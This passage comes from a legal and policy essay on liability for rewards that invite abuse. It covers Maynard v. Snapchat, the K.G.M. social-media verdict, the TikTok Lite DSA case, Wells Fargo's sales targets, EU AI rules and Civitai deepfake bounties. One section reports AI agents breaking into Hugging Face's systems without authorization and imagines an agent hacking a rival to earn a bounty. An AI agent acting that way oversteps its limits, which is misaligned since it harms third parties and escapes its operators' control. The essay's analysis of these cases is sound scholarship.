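Goldman is right that the Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't cover most complaints about online services, because they concern something a user published. Suppose the cooking app pays by the view, and a contributor sets fire to a neighbor's kitchen while filming an open-flame recipe. The neighbor can sue much as the parents did, because the fire caused damage whether or not anyone watched the video. The reader who gets botulism from published instructions and the newsreader harmed by the picture itself have weaker cases. They would do better to argue that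 the company was partly responsible for creating the content. The same issue arises when the company's own model makes the image, as in the suits against xAI.

### A driver who broke the law

The Georgia case that Goldman had relied on concerned a bystander, Wentworth Maynard. On September 10, 2015, Christal McGee, 19, hit the back of his car at 107 miles an hour and severely injured him. According to the Maynards' complaint, she had just told her passengers that she was trying to reach 100 miles an hour so she could post it on Snapchat. She later pleaded no contest to a criminal charge. Two Georgia courts threw out the Maynards' claim against Snap. The second ruled that a manufacturer has no duty to protect people from someone else's intentional and wrongful misuse of its product.

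Georgia's supreme court disagreed in March 2022. In *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.*, Justice Colvin wrote that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to reduce the foreseeable risks of its designs, and that state law makes no blanket exception for intentional or wrongful misuse. A manufacturer can still argue that the misuse was too unlikely to foresee, that it was unlikely enough to reasonably ignore, or that it was the sole legal cause of the injury, but courts must examine these points case by case.

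Two of the facts that Colvin thought could show foresight would trouble operators of online rewards. First, Snap had warned people not to use the app while driving. A warning shows that the company has thought about the danger, so the image company's rule against sexual pictures of real people would be evidence that it expected someone to make them. Second, the app kept installing updates, so the Maynards might be able to show that Snap kept releasing new versions after learning how people were using the filter. Most operators can likewise rewrite their terms overnight, while a carmaker cannot easily redesign a car it has already sold.

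Colvin also explained why the ruling would not make every phone maker liable for every distracted driver. In *Modisette v. Apple*, a California court rejected a claim against Apple by people hit by a driver who was using FaceTime, its video-calling service. Apple had done nothing to induce the reckless driving, while the Maynards alleged that Snap had encouraged it. An older Georgia case also limits liability for encouragement. Service station employees made loud noises to attract customers, and a distracted motorist caused a collision. The court held that the noise was not the legal cause because a collision was not the probable result of trying to get drivers' attention.

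Justice Bethel, dissenting with one colleague, argued that the user alone is responsible, because a manufacturer of a legal product needs to anticipate only lawful uses and a crime by the user breaks the chain of causation as a matter of law. Justice Warren found this "intuitively appealing" but could see no legal authority for it. She did agree with Snap that a company may pay heavily to defend a suit it eventually wins. Goldman worried about the same costs in *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software* and predicted many more such suits. Colvin answered the fear of "limitless" liability by arguing that Georgia juries divide damages according to fault, so Snap would pay only its share, but this part of the opinion did not have a majority.

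The case then went back to the court that had ruled for Snap. Doyle (2023), in *Maynard et al. v. Snapchat, Inc*, held that a jury could find the filter to be a legal cause of the crash, because a wrongful act that the company had reason to expect does not break the chain of causation. McGee was as free and well informed as any user could be, but two Georgia courts had now refused to dismiss the claims against Snap on that ground. Neither had yet heard evidence about what Snap knew.

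### The Restatement's rules on safer designs and other people's misconduct

Mosk's remark about a safer contest anticipated the 1998 Restatement's requirement of a reasonable alternative design. Under this requirement, the injured person must identify a change that was practical when the company sold the product and would have reduced their harm.

A court then compares the two designs. It considers how likely and how serious the danger was, what the change would have cost, and whether the change would have made the product less useful or created new dangers. Georgia courts also consider the user's ability to avoid the danger and whether losses could be spread through the price or insurance. A warning counts in the comparison, but it doesn't excuse a company that could reasonably have removed the danger.

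Snap, for example, could have hidden the speed shown in its filter whenever the phone was moving faster than thirty miles an hour. The change would probably have cost little, and the filter would still have worked for runners and cyclists. Train passengers would have lost something, but not much compared with a death. The filter would no longer have appealed to drivers who wanted to record themselves at 100 miles an hour, but a court would be unlikely to count that as a loss of usefulness.

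Under the Restatement, a court may also condemn a design without proof of a safer alternative if the design is extremely dangerous and has almost no use. Its example is an exploding cigar that sets fire to somebody's beard. The trial judge in *Lemmon* came close to putting the filter in this class because he saw no realistic purpose for it except recording high speeds. A reward for sexual images of real people without their consent would also belong there. Because a two-dollar reward for recipes would fall outside this class, the poisoned reader would have to propose better terms, such as payment only after a tester had cooked the dish, and show that those terms would have screened out this recipe.

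States apply the test differently. In California, if the injured person shows that a design caused the injury, a company facing a strict liability claim may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The Ninth Circuit treated Snapchat as a product when it decided that Section 230 did not apply, but a payment rule alone might not count as a product.

Plaintiffs can avoid this problem by suing for ordinary negligence. Under another Restatement, on physical and emotional harm, a person's conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of somebody else. The usual example is a driver who leaves the keys in an unlocked car where thieves are common, after which a thief takes the car and runs somebody over. Such conduct isn't always careless, so the court still has to weigh the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of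 preventing it, as Judge Hand did with the barge.

Leaving keys in a car makes theft easier for someone who already wants to steal, but a reward can also make someone want to do harm. KHJ's contest therefore falls well inside the rule. Goldberg and Zipursky object that such a rule would expose a fertilizer maker to claims from a bomber's victims. That objection is weaker against rewards, because the bomber is not trying to earn anything from the fertilizer maker. The objection has more force when the reward is only a minor motive. Someone who makes a sexual fake of a former girlfriend out of spite and collects fifty dollars for it would probably have made it without the money.

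### When the person harmed is the user

The largest recent verdict about the design of online platforms concerned harm to a user rather than harm caused by one. The plaintiff, K.G.M., was 20 at the time of trial and said that she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this worsened her mental health. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta, which owns Instagram, and by Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) calls the lawsuit the first of its kind. She won $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the punitive damages was $2.1 million and YouTube's was $900,000, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

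Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that Kaley had been addicted to what other people posted rather than to the platform. Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Meta and Google a new trial on June 9. She held that Section 230 does not address their design choices and noted that jurors had been told repeatedly not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

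Meta's argument is stronger in a case about an endless feed than it would be in one about a bounty. Nobody would watch hours of autoplay if the videos were blank, so it is hard to separate the feature's pull from the videos'. A bounty's pull is easier to isolate because it pays the same fifty dollars whatever else is on the page.

In other respects, *K.G.M.* is less useful for understanding reward schemes than the size of the verdict suggests. A design that invites overuse harms the person who uses it. The user in this case was a child, and no wrongdoer stood between the company and the injury, so there was almost no basis for arguing that somebody else freely chose to do wrong. When a reward invites abuse of others, the company can always blame the person who committed the abuse. The courts addressed that defense in *Weirum* and *Maynard* but did not have to in *K.G.M.*

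The companies' interests differ too. A platform that sells advertising earns more when people use it longer, so overuse is profitable up to the point where they become unwell. The cooking company loses money on every bad recipe it buys. The image company is more like Meta because it keeps a tenth of the price of each banned picture. A jury will more easily believe that a company chose not to look for harm if it sees that the company profited from it.

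Causation was harder to prove in Kaley's case than in Sentner's. Kaley had to convince jurors that particular features, and not her other difficulties, had worsened her mental health over many years, whereas Sentner's motive was clear because he went on to collect the prize after the crash.

Later events have not tested the verdict much. Meta and then Snap settled the next Los Angeles case during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* and *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. In a related group of federal cases, the Ninth Circuit refused to hear an early appeal by Meta. The court said Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Companies may therefore have to go through an expensive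 trial before an appeals court considers the defense, which is the cost Goldman worries about.

A California appeals court has also limited who can sue. It upheld a ruling that four school districts could not pursue negligence and nuisance claims over harm they said they suffered from the platforms' effect on children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Volunteers who read junk bug reports could face a similar obstacle, since they have lost time and patience but have not suffered the kind of injury negligence law usually compensates.

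### Judging a precaution after the harm

Mosk accused KHJ of confusing foreseeability with hindsight, but his own argument is also open to that criticism because the jurors who found the crash foreseeable already knew it had happened.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) measured how much knowing that harm occurred affects judgments about precautions. Participants read evidence about a city that could pay to keep an operator on duty at a drawbridge through the winter to reduce the risk of a flood. One group imagined a hearing before any flood and decided whether the city should take the precaution. Another group read parallel evidence, imagined a trial after a flood had damaged someone's property, and decided whether the city had been negligent not to take it. The instructions set the same threshold for both groups, a flood risk above 10%, which is the Hand rule's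 threshold when a precaution costs a tenth of the possible loss.

Of those looking ahead, 24% thought the risk justified the precaution. Of those looking back, 57% found the city negligent for not taking it, and this group also rated a flood as more likely. A third group got the trial version with a warning about hindsight and a request to think of other ways events could have turned out. It judged the city about as harshly as the group without the warning.

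The participants each read a summary, whereas real jurors sit through a trial and deliberate, so the size of the gap in courtrooms may differ. Some of the shift is also reasonable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 75% chance that the river floods in 2% of winters and a 25% chance that it floods in 20% of them. Before any flood, the estimated risk for a winter is 6.5%, which is below the threshold. After one flood, the 20% rate becomes the more likely one, and the estimate rises to about 16%. The new estimate is sound for the river, but it is the wrong number for judging the city, which had to decide before the flood, when the estimate was 6.5%.

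In a case like *Maynard*, as Colvin explained, foreseeability bears on whether the company had a duty, whether it broke that duty and whether the breach was a legal cause of the injury. Jurors who overestimate how obvious the danger was may therefore make the same mistake at more than one step, each time in the plaintiff's favor.

Evidence from before the harm is the best protection against hindsight bias. Steele's testimony that cars had followed him earlier is stronger evidence than anyone's impression, five years later, that the contest was dangerous. The *Lemmon* parents also relied on articles, a petition and crashes that came before their sons' deaths. Operators of online rewards usually have much more of this evidence than a radio station did, because they store every submission, complaint and payment with its date. If the image company's records show two hundred payments for banned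 pictures before the one of the newsreader, a court has little need to rely on hindsight. If they show none, a court should be more cautious, although Mosk was right that the first victim may still have a claim.

The law of evidence also offers some protection. In American federal courts, an injured person generally cannot use a repair made after the injury to prove that the company was negligent or its design defective. Courts may admit the repair for other purposes, such as showing that the change was feasible when the company denies it. Without this rule, jurors could have treated Snap's removal of the filter as an admission of fault, and an operator with a dangerous reward would have a reason to leave it running until the lawsuit ended.

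## How regulators have treated reward schemes

Unlike jurors, who judge a company after the harm has happened, a regulator can question a reward before it has hurt anyone, but then it has to act on a prediction. The European Commission, the EU's executive, did this in 2024 with a small payment scheme on TikTok.

### A euro a day for watching videos

In April 2024 TikTok released TikTok Lite, a low-bandwidth version of its app, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking them, following creators, inviting friends and logging in every day, and could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or coins to tip creators. According to ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*, TikTok said that it limited rewards to adults who had verified their age, and to one hour of viewing and one euro a day.

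The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, has its strictest rules for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) explains that these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including illegal content, harm to minors and serious harm to users' mental well-being, and take reasonable measures against them. They must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Lacourt (2024), *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*, reports that on April 17 the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce its assessment of its reward scheme. The Commission extended the deadline, received nothing, and on April 22 opened a formal case and threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok suspended it two days later.

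According to the Polish version of the European Commission's official summary of the case, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 5 sierpnia 2024 r* (2024), TikTok said it had done a preliminary analysis and concluded that the rewards should not have a critical impact, so it did not owe a full assessment. The Commission's provisional view was that TikTok did owe one, because paying people to use an app more was likely to affect compulsive use. Under TikTok's reading, a company that looks less carefully would have an advantage, since it would find less to assess. But companies have to guess which features a regulator will consider critical under the Commission's reading.

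The case ended on August 5, after 105 days. TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently and not to launch another programme that would get around the withdrawal. The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) calls this the first case the Commission closed under the DSA, and adds that breaking either promise would itself breach the law and could lead to fines. The Commission did not find that TikTok had broken the law or fine it, according to Communications Daily's *EC Closes TikTok DSA Case After Platform Ends Lite Rewards Program* (2024), and TikTok admitted no wrongdoing.

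The summary goes beyond the duty to assess. In the Commission's view, a feature that directly rewards regular and prolonged use creates a risk of addiction by design, so no extra safeguard could effectively remove that risk. The Commission considered withdrawal proportionate partly because TikTok had not offered a milder measure.

This reasoning is strongest when the rewarded conduct is itself harmful. Changing the terms could make the cooking company's offer safer, but no terms would make it safe to offer fifty dollars for a sexual fake of a newsreader. TikTok Lite falls between these cases, because an hour of videos is harmless for most adults and the daily limits were meant to stop people from earning by watching all night. Nobody established whether a euro a day made anyone's use compulsive. The scheme ran for only a few weeks, and because the case ended in a settlement, no court reviewed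 the Commission's reasoning.

People who watched videos for points did what TikTok wanted, so the company had no wrongdoer to blame, as in *K.G.M.* The DSA's duty to assess risks could still apply to rewards that lead people to harm others, because its list of risks includes illegal content and gender-based violence. If a platform as large as TikTok began paying users to make pictures on request, it would have to consider the risk of sexual deepfakes before launching the scheme.

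The image board, with its few thousand members, would not have that duty. The DSA mostly requires small hosts to act once they have been notified. They must give people a way to report illegal material, and they can lose their protection from liability if they know about such material and don't remove it promptly. The newsreader would therefore have to find the picture before she could report it.

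### Endless videos as a reward

The Commission has since applied the same two duties, assessing risks and reducing them, to features that pay users nothing. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) describes these features as constantly "rewarding" users with new content. The Commission faults TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and for relying on screen-time tools that users can easily dismiss. It wants TikTok to change its basic design, for instance by phasing out infinite scroll.

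The Commission made similar findings about Instagram and Facebook in July, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). In November it returned to TikTok, objecting in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that the more someone watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the app recommends. Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) notes that these findings matter to other large platforms with similar feeds.

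These findings are all preliminary, so the companies can still contest them. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out that the DSA neither prohibits nor defines addictive design, so the Commission has to argue from the Act's general duties. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, calls for binding rules on design instead of quick fixes.

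The Commission uses the word "reward" very broadly when it applies it to a new video, since almost any service people enjoy rewards them in that sense. TikTok could also drop its points without changing the app for anyone who liked watching videos, whereas ending infinite scroll would change it for everybody. Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that precautions fall on innocent users therefore has some force against the 2026 findings but very little against the 2024 case.

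### Wells Fargo's sales targets

American bank regulators were late to act on a far more harmful reward scheme at Wells Fargo. The bank wanted every household it served to hold eight of its products, under the slogan "eight is great". Branch employees who met their sales targets earned bonuses, and those who missed them risked losing their jobs. Thousands of employees responded by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Some moved customers' money into the new accounts without permission or made up email addresses to enroll people in online banking.

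On September 8, 2016, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and $50 million to the city and county of Los Angeles, for a total of $185 million. The two federal agencies used consent orders, under which a company accepts penalties without admitting the findings. The bank's own analysis had found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers may not have authorized, and a wider review in 2017 raised the possible total to 3.5 million accounts. Most of the accounts cost customers nothing, but about 85,000 of the deposit accounts had incurred about $2 million in fees, or roughly $24 each.

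Wells Fargo's chief executive, John Stumpf, told a newspaper that "there was no incentive to do bad things". The bank had rules against opening unauthorized accounts and had fired about 5,300 people for it over five years, and most employees had not cheated. This is the argument from choice, applied to employees instead of the contributor who sends in untested recipes.

The regulators disagreed. The OCC found that Wells Fargo's incentive plans had fostered the misconduct, and ordered the bank to build a system to oversee sales practices. The CFPB made it hire an independent consultant to review its procedures. The bank dropped its product sales goals for branch employees that October. The next year, a report commissioned by its independent directors also blamed the targets and the pressure to meet them. The report described a 2004 internal investigation, which found that employees felt they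 could not meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. The investigators recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals.

Heavier penalties followed. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. It lifted the limit only in June 2025. In January 2020 Stumpf accepted a $17.5 million fine and a lifetime ban from banking. A month later the bank paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. It admitted that it had pressured employees to meet unrealistic sales goals, which led thousands of them to open accounts under false pretenses or without customers' consent.

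Operators of open rewards can fairly object that the people who opened the Wells Fargo accounts were employees. An employer is generally responsible for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it was not careless itself, so regulators did not need the sales targets to hold Wells Fargo responsible for the accounts. The targets explained why the wrongs happened and what the bank had to fix. If the people abusing a reward scheme are strangers to its operator, a regulator or plaintiff would have to show that the scheme itself was at fault, as the Weirum family did with the radio contest.

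The employees also had less freedom than strangers do, because a teller who missed the targets could lose their salary, while a contributor who ignores the recipe offer loses nothing. A scheme is easier to blame when it includes penalties as well as rewards.

Wells Fargo knew the name of every employee who cheated, trained them, kept records of every account they opened and could fire them. It had nearly all the checks that an open scheme lacks, yet the cheating went on for years while the sales targets stayed in place. Verifying names and banning offenders is therefore unlikely to prevent much abuse by itself.

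The orders mostly required the bank to respond to misconduct it already knew about, rather than to anticipate problems. The CFPB tried to look ahead in a bulletin that November, which warned companies about unrealistic sales goals but did not prohibit incentive pay. Critics could fairly complain that regulators had also ignored warnings. In 2017, the OCC's review of its own work found that its examiners knew in early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about gaming of the bank's incentive plans and did not follow them up properly.

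### Paying for five stars

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) bans businesses from offering money or other incentives for reviews that express a particular sentiment, whether positive or negative. A company therefore cannot pay for negative reviews of a competitor. The ban is part of the FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, which was announced in August 2024 and took effect that October. It also covers implied conditions. A restaurant can offer a free dessert for a review, but not for a five-star review, and offering dessert to anyone who "tells the world how much they loved dinner" would probably break the rule too.

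The FTC does not have to show that the business foresaw any particular lie, because the violation is making the reward conditional on a particular opinion. This is effectively a rule about design, and the safer design is easy to adopt, since the business only has to stop specifying the opinion. A court can impose a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation, but only if the business knew it was breaking the rule or the circumstances fairly imply that it knew.

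A separate part of the rule prohibits businesses from buying reviews they know or should know are fake, including those written by a chatbot in the name of a nonexistent customer. Trade groups objected that this standard would make companies police reviews they had merely invited. The final rule excludes reviews that result from a general request for purchasers to describe their experiences, as well as platforms that merely host reviews.

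The rule therefore depends on the condition attached to a reward, as *Grokster* and the morphine case did in different ways. It does less to stop junk when that condition is neutral. A shop that pays for any review, good or bad, is not paying for a particular sentiment, but it may still get many machine-written positive reviews from people who assume it wants praise. Amazon had already concluded in 2016 that neutral wording was not enough, and it banned most reviews written in exchange for free or discounted products, except those in a program it ran itself.

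### Expecting misuse under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most explicit duty to expect misuse of AI. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Companies that provide high-risk systems must identify the risks that such misuse creates, then remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. They must also add controls for the risks they cannot remove, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. Like the American Restatement, the Act puts design changes before warnings.

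Suppose a recruitment site uses AI to shortlist job applicants, a high-risk use under the Act, and pays fifty euros to anyone who refers a candidate the system shortlists. People will soon use chatbots to tailor friends' CVs to the software, and some will invent qualifications. A provider that knew about the payment could hardly call this unforeseeable. It would have to look for ways to reduce the effect, perhaps by verifying qualifications before anyone gets paid.

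The cooking app's assistant and the image board's model would not ordinarily be high-risk systems, so this duty would not protect the poisoned reader or the newsreader. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, but those are large-scale risks. Lawmakers have addressed sexual fakes through narrower measures against the tools used to make them, including a Minnesota law on "nudification" and an EU ban.

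The definition also covers what people do with a system without mentioning their motives, which helps victims when a third party supplies the motive. If another party's website pays bounties for pictures made with a company's model, the company can foresee the misuse once the website is well known. But the duty falls on the model's provider, and the Act places no equivalent duty on a website that offers the bounties without providing or using a high-risk system itself.

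The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as the recruitment tool, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Companies had asked for more time, arguing that the required technical standards were not ready. More than a hundred civil society groups had opposed the wider package of changes as a rollback of digital rights. The companies have a point, because "reasonably foreseeable" gives an engineer little guidance on when to stop listing possible misuses. The delay also means that nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will read the phrase.

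### Europe's new product liability rules

Regulators enforce the AI Act's duties. Victims who want compensation will be able to use a new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985 and covers products placed on the EU market after December 9, 2026. The directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, while American courts have left that question open. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

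A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, and the directive's preamble extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the lapses of a distracted machine operator or the behavior of children. Sending in fifty untested recipes for money is foreseeable, but harder to call reasonable. Even so, a manufacturer generally cannot pay less under the directive because a third person's act also contributed to the damage. Victims can collect the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover some of it from the wrongdoer. In Georgia, by contrast, Justice Colvin expected juries to divide damages according to fault.

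Under the directive, a manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that appeared after it released a product, unless the defect comes from software or updates within its control. An operator that keeps changing an app from its own servers therefore cannot avoid liability just by showing that the app was safe at launch.

The preamble states that information is not a product, a limit that would matter a great deal to the victims in the running examples. This follows a 2021 decision of the EU's Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper. A columnist had recommended covering sore joints with grated horseradish for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A canning recipe looks much like the horseradish column, so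 the poisoned reader would have to argue that the defect lay in the assistant that drafted the recipe. Courts have yet to decide how to separate such software from the advice it gives.

The other limit is that victims can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological damage, damaged property and lost personal data. Invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not qualify on their own. The newsreader could claim for a diagnosed illness but not for humiliation or a lost contract.

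Manufacturers object mainly to the rules on proof. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to comply or if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. Industry groups have warned that these rules will push companies to settle weak claims. Consumer groups, by contrast, complain that the directive leaves too much out. The Commission had proposed a companion law to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that a company set a reward carelessly will therefore depend on each country's own law.

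### The Senate and rogue agents

In the United States, the latest push for liability came after AI agents broke into other organizations' computers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without authorization. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing about such attacks on September 30. Its chairman, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, summarized the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

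Several senators from both parties backed liability for makers and users of AI. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they argued liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks. Security economics and Britain's refund rule for payment fraud use the same reasoning.

Hawley's slogan would require payment for the damage even without foresight or a safer design. According to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, Hawley also said that AI developers should face product-liability standards. Under those standards, as set out in the 1998 Restatement, Hugging Face would usually have to show that OpenAI could have built its agents in a reasonably safer way, while under the slogan it would only have to show that the agents did the damage. Neither rule fits criminal punishment easily,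 since serious crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and an owner who tells an agent to "earn money" may have neither.

The legislation faces opposition. Hawley's position is at odds with much of the Republican Party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), and senators at the hearing disagreed about whether slowing AI down would let China take the lead. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told them that existing laws may already provide some ways to hold companies responsible. In a test of this, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law the day before the hearing. It asked for an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems, not for damages. OpenAI called the breach a serious incident and the suit "completely without merit".

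Even if the bill passes, it may not reach operators of open rewards. Suppose a cooking company offers two dollars a recipe, and an agent breaks into a rival's recipe library to collect the money. The bill targets whoever built the agent and whoever ran it, and the company did neither.

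## Whether rewards cause abuse or only attract it

The company whose offer led an agent into a rival's recipe library could still argue that the offer made little difference. It could say that an agent told to earn money, with no limits on how, would have found some other harmful way to earn it, and that the two dollars only decided whose computers it broke into. People who hold users responsible for abuse make much the same argument about human abusers. If abusers would have acted anyway, the reward changed very little and the blame stays with them. The operator bears more of the responsibility if the reward caused abuse that would not otherwise have happened.

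Counting abusive entries doesn't show how much abuse a reward caused, because the reward affects people differently. Suppose three contributors sell the cooking app untested canning recipes. Ana had never written a recipe before and wrote hers for the two dollars. Ben used to post one untested recipe a month on a blog and now writes one a day. Carla would have sold hers to another site if the app had not existed. The company sees a bad recipe and a payment each time. Without the offer, Ana's recipe and about twenty-nine in thirty of Ben's would not exist, but Carla's would have reached the public anyway.

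Carla's recipe counts against the company more in court than in an economist's estimate of total harm. A reader poisoned by the recipe can truthfully say that they would have been fine without the offer, because they never visit the other site. An economist would find the same number of botulism cases with or without the offer, but among different people. Sexual fakes are different because the main victim is the person in the picture. If the image board turns a maker away and the maker produces the same fake for another site, the newsreader is no better off. The claim that abusers would have done it anyway is therefore a stronger defense for the image board than for the cooking app, if it is true.

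### Paid requests on Civitai

Civitai introduced paid requests, called bounties, in the autumn of 2023. Requesters pay in Buzz, a currency that the site sells at 1,000 to the dollar. In November 2023, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many of the requests were for the likenesses of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a private person with no significant public presence online. Michele Alves, an Instagram influencer targeted by one request, told the reporters, "I don't know what measures I could take".

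Ghosh and colleagues later collected the 4,847 requests publicly listed on the site and dated from October 15, 2023 to January 30, 2025. Most asked for a LoRA, a small add-on file that teaches an image model a new subject or style. The researchers used Civitai's own ratings to identify adult material, had a language model sort the remaining requests by theme, and had a person check every suspected deepfake. Adult requests, a category that also includes graphic violence, made up 48% of the total. Their weekly share passed half by September 2024 and kept rising.

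They confirmed 323 requests for deepfakes of real people, or about 7%. Of these, 289 were for women and 31 for men. Only 24 were openly explicit, but anyone who obtains a LoRA of a real person can use it in private to make whatever pictures they like.

The payments were small, averaging $6.00 for adult requests and $5.30 for the rest, though some requesters also paid people outside the official system, so the true figures are higher. Even small payments may be worth the work, because making a LoRA can be quick. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that many LoRAs of real people needed as few as 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a computer with a powerful graphics card. At that speed, the average adult request pays $24 an hour, not counting time spent on losing entries.

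Between August 17 and 22, 2024, Civitai banned requests for depictions of real people. Such requests kept appearing, and Ghosh and colleagues could still find some when they wrote their paper. The site's standard notice that only work-safe images of real people are allowed was missing from ten of the 24 explicit requests. Civitai barely enforced the ban, so the continued requests do not prove that the demand would have found an outlet if the payments had really stopped.

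The larger difficulty is that every request in the study came with a payment. With no comparison group without bounties, the study cannot show how many of these pictures and models people would have made anyway. The rising share of adult requests is consistent with the money stimulating demand, but also with better image models or a change in who was using the site. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that such marketplaces may amplify demand over time, and they leave the reason for the growth to future research. The requester pays and the maker receives the money, so if the reward increased anything, it increased supply. Someone won the reward for 84% of the requests, so there was plenty of supply at six dollars.

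Deepfake models that nobody commissioned offer a rough comparison. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which they treated as deepfake models after an initial check. The first appeared in November 2022, the month the site launched and nearly a year before it had bounties. In December 2024 alone, users uploaded almost 2,400. Tips for these models totaled about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model. Even if all 323 requests, made over more than fifteen months, had each produced a model, they would equal about a seventh of that December's uploads.

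Uploads also jumped in August 2024, the month Civitai banned requests for real people. Hawkins and colleagues think the jump is explained by Flux, a more capable open image model released that month. If bounties had been driving the production of deepfakes, the ban should have reduced or at least slowed uploads, so better tools evidently mattered much more than the bounties did.

These figures are the best evidence in this field for the view that a reward mostly attracts people who would have acted anyway. They don't show that Civitai as a whole did nothing to encourage abuse, because its users downloaded the celebrity models almost 15 million times, and makers may well have wanted the audience the site gave them. An operator can encourage abuse with download counts as well as money.

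The totals also give little information about whom the bounties affected. Hobbyists mostly choose famous people. Among the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 46 were of people who work in television and film and 25 were of musicians. A stranger who makes a model of an actor can expect thousands of downloads, but probably only the person who requested a model of a former classmate would want it. Few strangers would make that model for free, so payment probably matters most when the target is a private person, who is also the least able to defend themselves. 404 Media's example shows that such requests existed, but not how common they were.

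In May 2025 Civitai extended its ban from requests to the whole site. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), a study that counted 33,804 add-ons depicting real people on Civitai, cites reports that about 5,000 deepfake models then moved to Hugging Face. Some of the abuse clearly relocated, as Carla's recipe would have. But these were finished models that people had saved, and moving a copy takes only a few minutes, so the move is weak evidence that the same people would have gone on making new ones.

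### Packages with no use except to earn the reward

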